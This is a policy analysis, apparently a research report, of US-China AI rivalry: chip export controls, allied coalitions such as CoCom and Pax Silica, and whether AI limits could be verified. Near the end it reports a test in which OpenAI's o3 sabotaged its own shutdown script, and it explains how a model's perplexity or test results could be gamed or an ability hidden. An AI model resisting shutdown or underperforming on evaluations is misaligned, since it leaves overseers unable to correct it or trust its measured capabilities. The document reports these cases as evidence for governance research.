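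The controls did not cause the faster growth. They covered the chips that AI data centres need, just as demand for them was taking off, and CSIS offers the AI boom as one explanation. The sample also favours successful firms, because it includes only those still in the index two years later. Lost Chinese sales did not visibly reduce research spending at these companies, but the companies might have spent even more without the controls. Crosignani and colleagues likewise found no significant fall in capital spending, so the affected suppliers may have protected long-term investment and cut jobs instead.

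### What data would settle the matter

Better production data would help a great deal, because Epoch AI has to piece together Huawei's output from other analysts' estimates. Figures for SMIC's working chips per wafer and Chinese firms' output of high-bandwidth memory would show whether China is catching up in manufacturing or only buying more of what it already makes. To measure the controls' effect on models, researchers would need to know which chips each Chinese laboratory used, including smuggled and rented ones, and how long shortages of compute delayed its projects. They could then see whether laboratories that received H200s released better models sooner than similar laboratories that did not.

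Researchers could test whether controls speed up self-sufficiency by repeating Liu and colleagues' design with the equipment rules of 2022 to 2024, comparing types of chipmaking machine that Washington restricted with similar types that it did not. If Chinese manufacturers' share of sales rose equally fast in both groups, Beijing's subsidies or a general fear of future controls would be a better explanation than the restrictions. A faster rise among the restricted machines would support the claim that the controls backfired, provided the Chinese replacements worked well enough to produce advanced chips. The military effect would be the hardest to measure, because researchers would need to know what the Chinese armed forces do with the chips they obtain and what they would have done with more.

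## Whether allies and other states follow the United States or China

The United States cannot by itself keep advanced chipmaking equipment out of China, because companies in other countries also make it. ASML is Dutch, and Tokyo Electron, which sells other machines that chip factories need, is Japanese. Other chokepoints are in South Korea and Taiwan. If American toolmakers stop selling to a Chinese factory and a Japanese firm sells it an equivalent machine, the American firms lose a customer with very little effect on China.

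### Balancing, bandwagoning and hedging

International relations scholars describe three ways a state can respond to a powerful one. It can balance by joining others against that power, bandwagon by taking its side, or hedge by keeping ties with rival powers and avoiding choices that would be hard to reverse. A country would be balancing if it stopped selling China chipmaking tools because it feared Chinese power, and hedging if it ran Chinese models on American chips. The political scientist Stephen Walt argued that states balance against threats more than against power alone, and that a nearby power usually seems more threatening than a distant one. On that view, Japan has more reason than the Netherlands to restrict sales to China.

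An ally also has to manage the fear that its partner will not help when needed (abandonment) and the fear that its partner will drag it into a conflict it does not want (entrapment). Glenn Snyder, who developed this idea in the 1980s, pointed out that reducing one fear often increases the other. If South Korea copied every American control, it would reassure Washington but invite retaliation from Beijing. China has already told South Korea not to export equipment containing Chinese rare earths to American military contractors, according to Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now* (*Texas National Security Review*, 2025).

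Abandonment can also be commercial. In 2025 the Trump administration resumed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and also lifted its restrictions on chip-design software, reportedly in exchange for looser Chinese controls on minerals. An ally that gives up Chinese customers at Washington's request has to consider whether Washington will later lift the restriction in a deal with Beijing.

### The Cold War precedent

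From 1949 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan tried to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. CoCom had no treaty. Its members met in Paris and agreed on lists of banned goods, and this informality suited governments that did not want to publicize their discrimination against Soviet trade.

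Lind and Mastanduno think CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its lists of controlled exports were fairly short and Washington usually deferred to its partners. Discipline weakened during the détente of the 1970s. Members could request exceptions, which grew to thousands a year. As Washington requested more for American companies, other governments did the same. One American exception covered machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped the Soviets improve their missile guidance.

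The best-known violation came to light in 1987. Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold Soviet buyers advanced milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had earlier refused to sell, but agreed after learning that French firms were selling the Soviets similar equipment.

US attempts at enforcement caused a worse quarrel. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the Reagan administration imposed sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union and applied them to European firms, some of which had contracts for a Soviet gas pipeline. Margaret Thatcher said Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend". European governments told their companies to ignore the embargo and honour their contracts.

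CoCom's effect is hard to judge. The Pentagon calculated that Soviet spying and smuggling cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. Lind and Mastanduno argue that the controls held the Soviet economy back less than its own inability to absorb foreign technology did. Their argument resembles Ding's account of the Soviet Union, but they draw a less comforting lesson about China, whose companies have absorbed foreign technology well in industries such as solar power and batteries.

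Lind and Mastanduno expect allied cooperation to be harder today than it was under CoCom, for three reasons. The Soviet Union threatened nearly every CoCom member, while the Netherlands and Germany face no direct threat from China. Trade with the Warsaw Pact was at most 10 per cent of members' total trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. CoCom's decisions also applied to all members at once, but Washington now negotiates with one government at a time. The United States and its close partners still control the most important technology, which favours cooperation as much as it did then.

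Lind and Mastanduno therefore oppose proposals for a new CoCom. A formal body would force countries to choose between the United States and China, and some, such as South Korea, might decline to join. Washington would then be tempted to punish them. The worry is reasonable, but the United States may have more power over foreign firms than it did in 1982, because almost every chip factory depends on some American equipment or design software. Lind and Mastanduno describe plenty of friction among today's partners, but no open defiance like that over the pipeline.

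Using such power can weaken it. When American rules covered foreign satellites containing American parts, manufacturers began designing satellites without those parts. American firms' share of the world satellite market fell from 63 per cent in 1998 to 41 per cent in 2005.

### How the Netherlands and Japan agreed to controls

The United States announced its main controls in October 2022, before its partners had matching rules. By agreement with Washington, Japan and the Netherlands also restricted certain chipmaking equipment, with Japan's rules taking effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September. Chinese firms used the delay to stockpile lithography machines, chemicals and other supplies.

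A former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch agreed to the controls only "under significant duress", with "hammers in the background", meaning American rules that reach foreign companies. This is one American's account, and Dutch officials may also have had security reasons. But if the account is right, the Netherlands was avoiding an American penalty more than balancing against China. The motive would matter if Washington dropped the threat, because a government that feared China would keep its controls anyway.

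Japan's motives seem more mixed. It has a territorial dispute with China and has been building up its armed forces. The *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit*, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in December 2025, called economic cooperation, including on security, "an indispensable part of our Alliance cooperation". Yet Japan avoided naming China in its export rules and resisted an American request to restrict chemicals, a major Japanese export.

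South Korea has passed no controls of its own. Its companies comply with American rules, so Seoul can cooperate in practice without adopting an anti-China law that Beijing could punish. The Biden administration made this easier by giving Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC waivers to send some restricted technology to their own factories in China, which kept the coalition together but weakened the embargo.

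The Biden administration warned allies that it might use its most severe trade restrictions if the equipment makers ASML and Tokyo Electron kept giving China access to advanced technology. In 2025, Trump administration officials negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese governments to stop the two companies' engineers from maintaining machines at Chinese factories. A ban would affect equipment that China already owns, but ASML has promised its customers this service in its contracts.

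### Who sold more to China

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, measures how other countries' exports to China changed when the United States restricted its own. It uses monthly trade data from January 2017 to August 2024 for the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore and South Korea, and covers 32 product categories and four rounds of American controls between 2020 and 2023. Using difference-in-differences, it compares exports of the affected products to China with exports of other products and exports to other destinations.

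American chip exports to China fell by 21 per cent. American equipment exports showed no statistically significant change, but other countries' equipment exports to China rose by an average of 66 per cent, or about $11.45 billion a year. EU equipment exports rose by 139 per cent and Japanese equipment exports by 65 per cent. Taiwan was the only exporter whose sales of both chips and equipment fell, which Bonnet and colleagues attribute to its close integration with the American industry.

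American equipment sales did not fall significantly, so European and Japanese firms were mostly making additional sales rather than taking American firms' customers. Bonnet and colleagues think Chinese buyers were preparing for tighter restrictions. The increase in sales became visible after about eight months and then persisted. It was much larger after the November 2023 controls (74 per cent) than after those of October 2022 (28 per cent).

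Another possible cause is China's industrial policy. Beijing was subsidising new chip factories in the same years, and the study's method would have trouble separating the effect of American controls from a boom in Chinese demand for chipmaking machines. The product categories are also too broad to show whether allied companies sold machines as advanced as those Washington wanted to block. The study is stronger evidence that the controls failed to reduce China's overall supply of foreign equipment than that allies refused to cooperate with Washington.

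States that do not follow American restrictions on chip sales to China could gain a lot of business. *Decoupling Risks*, by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, estimates who would gain if American chip firms stopped selling to China altogether. It takes the American firms' $77 billion of sales to China in 2024 and divides them among the remaining producers according to their existing market shares. It also models a milder case in which the Entity List costs American firms a tenth of those sales.

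| Firms based in | Extra sales in the first year, full decoupling | Extra sales, Entity List only |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | $20.6 billion | $2.1 billion |
| European Union | $15.3 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Taiwan | $14.1 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Japan | $12.3 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Mainland China | $9.1 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Other countries | $5.3 billion | $0.5 billion |

South Korea would gain the most because Samsung and SK Hynix dominate memory chips, where South Korean firms would gain $16.1 billion. Firms in the four partner economies would together gain about $62 billion, nearly seven times as much as Chinese firms.

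The calculation illustrates why foreign firms might be tempted to fill the gap, but it is not a forecast. It assumes that they have the capacity to do so and that Washington would not use its foreign direct product rules, which exist partly to stop them. ITIF wants the United States to keep semiconductor controls to a minimum, and its main scenario assumes far broader controls than those in force. Still, the figures help explain why Washington relies on penalties as well as persuasion.

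### Pax Silica

The Trump administration has tried to give the coalition a more positive purpose. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Nine countries attended the first summit, but only seven signed its declaration, according to Digital Watch's *Nations unite to strengthen AI and chip networks*. Particle.news' *U.S. and Partners Sign Pax Silica to Build Trusted AI Supply Chains* identifies the two that did not sign as the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates.

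Ten more countries joined Pax Silica on 25 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026) reports that the European Union, the Netherlands, Germany and Greece joined that month. Nearly three dozen countries also signed a separate declaration favouring pro-growth AI policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

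On 15 November 2026, the State Department secured a more specific agreement, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Ten governments signed it: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom. Some early reports, such as InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026), counted nine because they left out Singapore.

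The signatories agreed to treat the security of AI technologies and the infrastructure behind them as a shared responsibility. The declaration covers software, materials and know-how, as well as ports, energy systems and communications. It provides for five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs and technology protection.

The AI supply chain security declaration does not commit its signatories to stop selling any particular product to China. *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), notes that the signatories have no common control list and no legally binding export restrictions. In that respect the declaration is weaker than CoCom, which at least had agreed lists. It also does not name China, which makes it easier for a hedging government to sign.

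The Netherlands, the most important country for lithography, was not among the ten signatories. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state in charge of the initiative, expected it to sign the following week, along with Germany, Sweden and the European Commission. Some EU members worried that Washington's proposals were too broad and could limit Europe's freedom to regulate technology. On 25 November, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, still described the agreement as one between the United States and nine partners, and called the group "an exclusive small circle".

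Washington's financial commitment is also unclear. In March 2026 the State Department announced plans to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. A separate plan offers up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama. The system would compare shipping records with customs declarations, which could help officials find diverted chips.

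American policy on chip sales may weaken the coalition more than a shortage of money would. Soon after launching Pax Silica, Helberg defended letting Nvidia sell some AI chips to China, saying the administration had "struck the right balance", according to Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*. CoCom's members asked for more exceptions when they saw Washington asking for them. A Dutch or Japanese minister could now ask why ASML or Tokyo Electron should give up Chinese sales while Nvidia applies for permission to make them.

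### The Gulf states and countries outside both camps

The UAE and Qatar have capital and cheap energy and want American chips for their data centres, but they have no chipmaking industry to withhold from China. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 of the UAE and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) reports that the UAE, which had not signed at the first Pax Silica summit, signed the San Francisco Declaration a year after that deal. Saudi Arabia did not sign the declaration.

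These deals look more like bandwagoning for profit than balancing, because the Gulf states are buying access to the leading technology and have little reason to fear China. The November 2026 US rule on renting computing power to Chinese companies makes it harder for these states to serve both sides in AI, although they can still sell oil to China and buy other Chinese technology.

Poorer countries have less to offer Washington, and Chinese open-weight models give them another option. A government or company can adapt a Chinese model to a local language without paying its developer or asking Beijing's permission, so using one does not show that a country has sided with China. Users also need chips, and the best chips come from a supply chain that Washington can restrict, so a Malaysian company could easily run a Chinese model on American processors.

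China would gain more influence if these countries also bought its chips, cloud services and data centres. Helberg hopes to prevent China from gaining influence through transport in a similar way. In an interview quoted by Gizmodo, he said that partners could jointly "block China's Belt and Road Initiative", Beijing's programme of infrastructure abroad, by denying it ports, highways and logistics corridors. Many governments that want new ports would see this as a demand to choose sides.

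### Two blocs in research?

Research links show how scientists in different countries have aligned themselves, regardless of the agreements their governments have signed. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, examined almost 2 million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021. For each pair of countries, they compared the numbers of joint papers and citations with those expected from each country's overall activity.

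Raw counts of joint papers mostly reflect size, so Gallo and colleagues compare them with the number expected by chance. In 2021 Italian researchers wrote 198 papers with French colleagues and Tunisians wrote 52, but France accounted for about 15 per cent of Tunisia's international collaborations and 5 per cent of Italy's. Gallo and colleagues count a link between two countries as significant if it is more than two standard deviations stronger than expected. For example, if 100 joint papers are expected, with a standard deviation of 10, then 125 papers would be 2.5 standard deviations above expectation. By that test, the United States had strong research ties with 46 countries in 2017–2021 and China with 17.

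The United States and China have moved apart since 2000. They write more papers together than they used to, but the number has grown more slowly than their output would predict. Other countries do not divide neatly between them:

| Country | Pax Silica | San Francisco Declaration | Trend in AI research ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Signed December 2025 | Signed | Towards the US, away from China |
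| Germany | Joined June 2026 | Expected to sign | Towards the US, away from China |
| Netherlands | Joined June 2026 | Expected to sign | Towards both |
| Japan, Israel | Signed December 2025 | Signed | Towards both |
| Australia | Signed December 2025 | Signed | Towards China |
| South Korea, Singapore | Signed December 2025 | Signed | Towards China, away from the US |
| India | Joined by November 2026 | Signed | Towards China, away from the US |
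| Taiwan | Guest | Not a signatory | Towards China, away from the US |

Seven of the US partners in the table signed the San Francisco Declaration, but of these only the United Kingdom fits a simple division into two blocs. Three of the other six had been moving away from the United States in research.

These co-authorship patterns do not show that South Korea or India sides with China, since researchers choose co-authors for their own reasons and India still works with the United States more than chance would predict. The data on AI papers also end in 2021, before the main chip controls and the boom in commercial AI, and companies no longer publish much of their most important work. Later data could show that the controls and tighter research security have brought scientists' collaborations into line with their governments' policies.

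The evidence for an American bloc is strongest in advanced chipmaking, where Washington can punish foreign firms that supply China. It includes the Dutch and Japanese export controls, South Korean companies' compliance and the fall in Taiwanese exports. Hedging is more common where Washington has less control. European and Japanese firms sold China far more equipment, Asian partners drew closer to China in research, and governments signed a declaration that does not name an adversary or ban any sales. The evidence for a Chinese bloc is weaker. Beijing attracts users for its models and partners for its scientists, but neither requires a government to turn against the United States.

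## Whether limits on AI could be agreed and checked

Unlike export controls, which need the cooperation of allies, a limit on AI itself would need the cooperation of the rival. Each government would want verification, a way to check that the other was complying. Research on past arms control suggests that this need for verification is the main reason rivals so seldom agree to limits.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, start from a puzzle like Fearon's about war. Arming is expensive, and two rivals could usually reach the same balance of power for less by both holding back, yet they rarely do. The fear that the other side will cheat in secret, which is the usual explanation, can only be part of the reason, because a state can make cheating visible by letting inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors also see things unrelated to the agreement, some of which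 would help the inspectors' government win a war.

### How much inspection is enough, and how much is too much

In their model, one state may arm and another watches it. The first state will keep an agreement if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance of detecting an effort that has not yet succeeded, and *k* is the cost of the effort. *G* is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapons than under punishment, *S* is what the agreement saves the two sides by avoiding an arms race or war, and δ is the weight on the next period. The left side is the most a cheat can lose by forfeiting the agreement's benefits, and the right side is its expected gain.

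Suppose *S* is 1, *G* is 5, *k* is 0.1 and δ is 0.9. Inspectors then need to catch about 32 per cent of attempts if a secret effort has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, and about 86 per cent if the chance is 20 per cent. A technology that can advance suddenly therefore requires much closer inspection.

Closer inspection may endanger the state that accepts it, because inspectors could learn enough to make an attack attractive. If inspectors had to catch 86 per cent of attempts to cheat for an agreement to hold, but the inspected state could safely allow them to catch only 70 per cent, no agreement would work. In the model, an agreement is always possible if inspectors learn only whether the state is complying, however tempting cheating might be. The practical task is therefore to find checks that show whether a state is complying and reveal little else.

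Iraq is the clearest of their cases. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had something to hide.

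Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because nobody could build one unnoticed. They failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks were, and that France would then doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

When the United States and the Soviet Union banned a class of land-based missiles in the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, they agreed on checks that limited what each side revealed. The United States had first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, but then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories, so the two sides settled for narrower checks. At one missile factory, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

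These cases, together with the rest of the Cold War arms race, account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but they are only a few rivalries. A government can also use secrecy as an excuse to reject a limit it dislikes for other reasons. The Iraqi recordings are strong evidence because Saddam was not trying to persuade foreigners in them.

### Why AI may be in the "dead zone"

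The severity of this problem depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception*, by Vaynman and Volpe, compares technologies on two variables. Distinguishability determines how closely inspectors have to look. Integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors might see.

| | Military and civilian uses look different | Military and civilian uses look alike |
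|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range missiles after 1970: agreements with various kinds of checks | Nuclear technology: an agreement with intrusive inspections |
| **Many uses** | Warships: agreements that relied on each side's own intelligence | Cyber weapons: no agreement |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right cell the "dead zone". Anti-satellite weapons show how it prevents agreement. Three rounds of US–Soviet talks on these weapons failed. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The United States said the Shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections thorough enough to settle such questions could pose an unacceptable risk of exposing secrets.

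They expect AI to fall into the same category. A model that plans deliveries can also plan military supply, and no one could tell from the computer running it which it was doing. To find out, inspectors might need to see the algorithms, the training data and how the armed forces use the system, which would expose military weaknesses and commercial secrets.

The evidence is good for the general theory but thinner for the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe coded 29 episodes involving 24 technologies and found strong support in 23 of them. Only five episodes fall in the dead zone, and one of those, biological weapons since 1953, did produce a treaty, though without verification. AI is not among the 24 technologies. The data exclude technologies that improve weapons without being weapons themselves, such as electricity, and much military AI fits that description. The conclusion about AI is therefore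 an inference from drones, cyber weapons and satellites.

A technology can also move from one cell to another. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, and an American proposal to freeze missile numbers failed. By the 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos while the space rockets were still on open launch pads, and the superpowers agreed on limits. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the agreement, whereas Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on the missiles and space rockets looking different by then. Governments that want to limit AI should invest in ways of detecting it if better satellites were the main cause, or try to make military AI look different from civilian AI if the change in appearance mattered more.

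### A cartel to keep military AI recognisable

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe propose that a "cartel" of leading states and companies set standards to keep AI-enabled weapons recognisable, without limiting AI as such. Military systems might carry a digital watermark, run on special chips or isolated networks, and have to show how they reached a decision. Members would audit one another, and a country outside the cartel would have to adopt the standards to buy advanced military AI from a member.

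They argue that the leading powers would benefit from this. A weapon that rivals can see deters them better, and a government that can count its rival's weapons can still negotiate limits later. Membership would also make later cheating harder. Iran, for example, had more trouble hiding its nuclear work because it had already accepted inspections. They think neither the United States alone nor the United States and China together could set the rules, since other governments and many private companies also develop AI.

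Companies have joined schemes that restrict them for three reasons:

- **Higher prices or more customers.** Certified timber sells for more, and some large retailers refuse to stock any other kind. Defence ministries could likewise buy only from AI companies that met the standards.
- **Fear of exclusion.** The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because staying out could have cost it $600 million a year in sales.
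- **Help from governments.** In the Kimberley Process, which certifies diamonds, states supply customs checks that no mining company could run itself.

The comparison with timber is weak, because a timber buyer wants others to know the wood is certified, while an army may prefer that nobody recognises its software. A watermark also identifies only systems whose owners apply it. Inspectors looking for unmarked military systems would have to search civilian ones, which would bring back the problem the cartel was meant to avoid. Special hardware would help more, since it is harder to remove, but C4ADS found Chinese military-linked buyers acquiring ordinary commercial chips in small numbers. The cartel would also do little about the danger that most worries both Brundage and Rendall and colleagues, which is a civilian system that its makers cannot control.

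Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that the cartel could work only if any secret lead is short, cheating brings only a modest advantage, and the rules do not expose company secrets. They also assume that outsiders will learn of breakthroughs quickly because companies publicise them. That assumption looks less safe after the cryptographic discoveries of December 2026, which came from unreleased models. Anyone who expects a decisive strategic advantage from AI would also deny that the gain from cheating could be modest.

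### What inspectors would measure

A limit on the most powerful AI systems could be easier to check than a limit on military uses, because training such systems takes a great deal of hardware. Inspectors could count chips, examine data centres, add up the calculations in a training run or test the finished model. In July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues published an Oxford report on the subject, *Verification for International AI Governance*.

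| Limit on | Inspectors would check | A cheat could | Checks in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Who holds them and where | Smuggle chips or make them secretly | US licences, with laboratory tests and lists of some remote users |
| Data centres | Buildings, power supply and equipment | Spread chips over small sites | US licences for large sites serving Chinese companies; outside estimates of size |
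| Training runs | Total calculations | Split up a run or disguise it as ordinary use | No mutual inspections |
| Models | Performance on tests | Withhold a model or hide an ability | Voluntary testing in the US and UK; tests of released Chinese models |

None of the checks in the last column lets the United States and China verify a shared limit. The chip licences enforce American law, and the test results cover models that developers choose to release or submit.

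The number of calculations in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip, the share of that speed they achieve, and the time they run. If 10,000 chips can each do 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second and achieve 40 per cent of that for 100 days, the run uses about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. A developer with only 1,000 such chips would need nearly three years for the same run, so small sites pose little threat unless their owners can link them together.

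Inspectors could check a declared data centre by sampling its chips. Suppose a forbidden run uses 1 per cent of the chips and a check always reveals what a chip has been doing. If inspectors check 300 chips at random, they have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one used in the run (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>). To make such checks possible, chips could keep tamper-proof records of their work. Inspectors could then repeat a short stretch of the training on a trusted computer inside the site, which would give them only a yes or no answer, much as the INF sensor did. Before relying on this, governments would have to test whether an owner could falsify the records and whether the equipment could leak the model.

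Random checks do not work on chips that inspectors do not know about. Even by Epoch AI's lowest estimate, the computing power smuggled into China would be enough for many runs like the one above. A reliable limit would therefore have to begin with a count of existing chips, and China would have to declare some that it obtained in violation of American law.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports the researcher Mauricio Baker's argument that focusing on chips could make AI verification about as manageable as nuclear verification, provided governments prepare the methods in advance. The paper also reports limits to the comparison between chips and uranium. Chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and controlling the chips that trained a model no longer contains it once someone has released its parameters. Better algorithms also weaken a limit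 on the number of calculations. If developers needed half as many calculations for a given ability each year, a limit that blocked a dangerous system today would eventually allow it unless governments kept lowering the limit.

### The dispute over a yardstick

Testing models directly would avoid that last problem, but only if developers agreed on what to test. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as a measure.

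Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score means better prediction. If the model assigns a probability *p* to each word that actually comes next, its perplexity over *N* words is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*). A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives each a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also expected a limit on perplexity to push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Brundage distrusts and which can make a model better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text.

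A company could game the measure by adjusting its model to spread its guesses more evenly. Suppose the model gives the correct next word a probability of one half, and the adjustment lowers this to one quarter but keeps that word as the model's first choice. The model's perplexity doubles from 2 to 4, which makes it look much weaker, but it still produces the same text if it always writes its first choice.

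In Coe and Vaynman's terms, measuring perplexity would protect secrets but detect violations poorly. A company could let a trusted tester run the model on unseen text and report one number, which would reveal little about how the company built the model but would not reliably show whether it had exceeded the limit. A broad set of practical tests would be harder to cheat on, though a developer could still train a model to fail them, and testers might have to see more of the model to notice. The proposal also concerns agreements between companies, and American companies that adopted it would still need some assurance about Chinese models, including those that nobody outside their developers had seen.

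### The nuclear precedent

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of them discuss the Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the United Nations in 1946. Under the plan, an international body would have controlled the raw materials for nuclear weapons and had a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Other works in the review also blame the plan's failure on the early Cold War, excessive secrecy, fears about sovereignty and American domestic politics. Beijing could easily take the same view as the Soviet Union if asked to freeze AI while American models lead.

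The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 barred countries without nuclear weapons from acquiring them but let them produce nuclear fuel under inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading. Governments could also tolerate the inspections because inspecting a nuclear power station reveals little about a country's armed forces. West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw that inspections would make a Soviet attack less likely by showing Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

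The treaty mainly restrained countries other than the two superpowers that promoted it. A close equivalent for AI would be a US–China agreement to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and smaller states. This might be easier to reach than a limit on the two countries' own frontier models, but it would not stop them from racing each other.

Scholars often propose an "IAEA for AI", but most of the analyses Hatz reviewed stress its limits. Private companies lead AI development, and the software is hard to track and changes faster than international bodies do. Governments also disagree about the danger, whereas after Hiroshima nobody doubted what an atomic bomb could do. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because it supplies concepts, shows which failures to avoid and makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss. These are fair reasons to study nuclear history, but they give little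 reason to expect a treaty. The review covers only works written to draw lessons from nuclear history, so it cannot show how many experts find the comparison helpful.

### The case against any agreement

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that the United States should not seek limits on AI at all. They call AI arms control a "category error" because arms control relies on counting weapons, whereas AI is a general capability that depends on chips, electricity and skilled people. They add that the same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email "with no inspectable change in inventory".

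They argue that China favours AI arms control partly because American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would let Chinese companies ignore it. They add that China is behind, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's long record of breaking agreements. They also cite President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme of 1953, which spread nuclear technology for civilian use and sometimes helped countries build weapons. They want Washington to deny China chips, software, cloud services and expertise as broadly as possible, and to develop AI as fast as it can.

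Dodge and Hochberg's warning about cheating is serious. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile, though the treaty's inspections had ended long before. But Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that a state will cheat if it benefits from doing so, so a rival's bad intentions do not rule out an agreement that inspectors can check. Versailles is also a poor example of failed verification because, as Dodge and Hochberg say, other governments knew about the German violations and chose not to act. Coe and Vaynman find that even French officials admitted the inspections had worked while they lasted. Versailles shows that governments also have to decide in advance how they will respond to a violation.

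Dodge and Hochberg's own policy is also in tension with their claim that computing time cannot be inspected or capped, because they want the United States to police chips, cloud access and even chips already abroad. If American officials can find out who uses those chips, inspectors could use similar methods to check a treaty. If they cannot, it will also be difficult to deny China computing power. Dodge and Hochberg could answer that export controls are useful even when they are partly evaded, while a treaty that others evaded might constrain only the United States.

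Who gains from a slowdown depends on the type of limit. If the limit were a fixed ceiling, American companies would reach it first and stop, and Chinese companies, four to eight months behind, would soon catch up even if nobody cheated. A limit that rose gradually for both countries, or a cap on the growth of computing power, could preserve more of the American lead but would give Beijing less reason to sign. An agreement would have to offer both governments something they valued more than their relative position, such as a lower risk of losing control of AI.

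Dodge and Hochberg provide some evidence of that shared danger by describing a 2025 test of OpenAI's o3 model. The model sabotaged its own shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in seven of 100 when told to allow the shutdown. They conclude that controlling the spread of such systems is very important, but they see no role for China in that effort.

### What would change minds

A realistic trial could test most of these claims. The United States and an ally could set up a large data centre with monitoring equipment and have one team try to hide a forbidden training run in it. A second team would act as inspectors, and a third would try to use the inspections to steal the model or learn what the armed forces were doing with it. The trial would measure the share of forbidden runs the inspectors caught and the secrets the inspections exposed. If the inspectors caught nearly every run and the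 inspections revealed almost nothing else, the claim that AI is in the dead zone would be much weaker, at least for limits on large training runs. If the inspectors could catch cheats only by reading the model's parameters and users' data, Vaynman and Volpe would be right.

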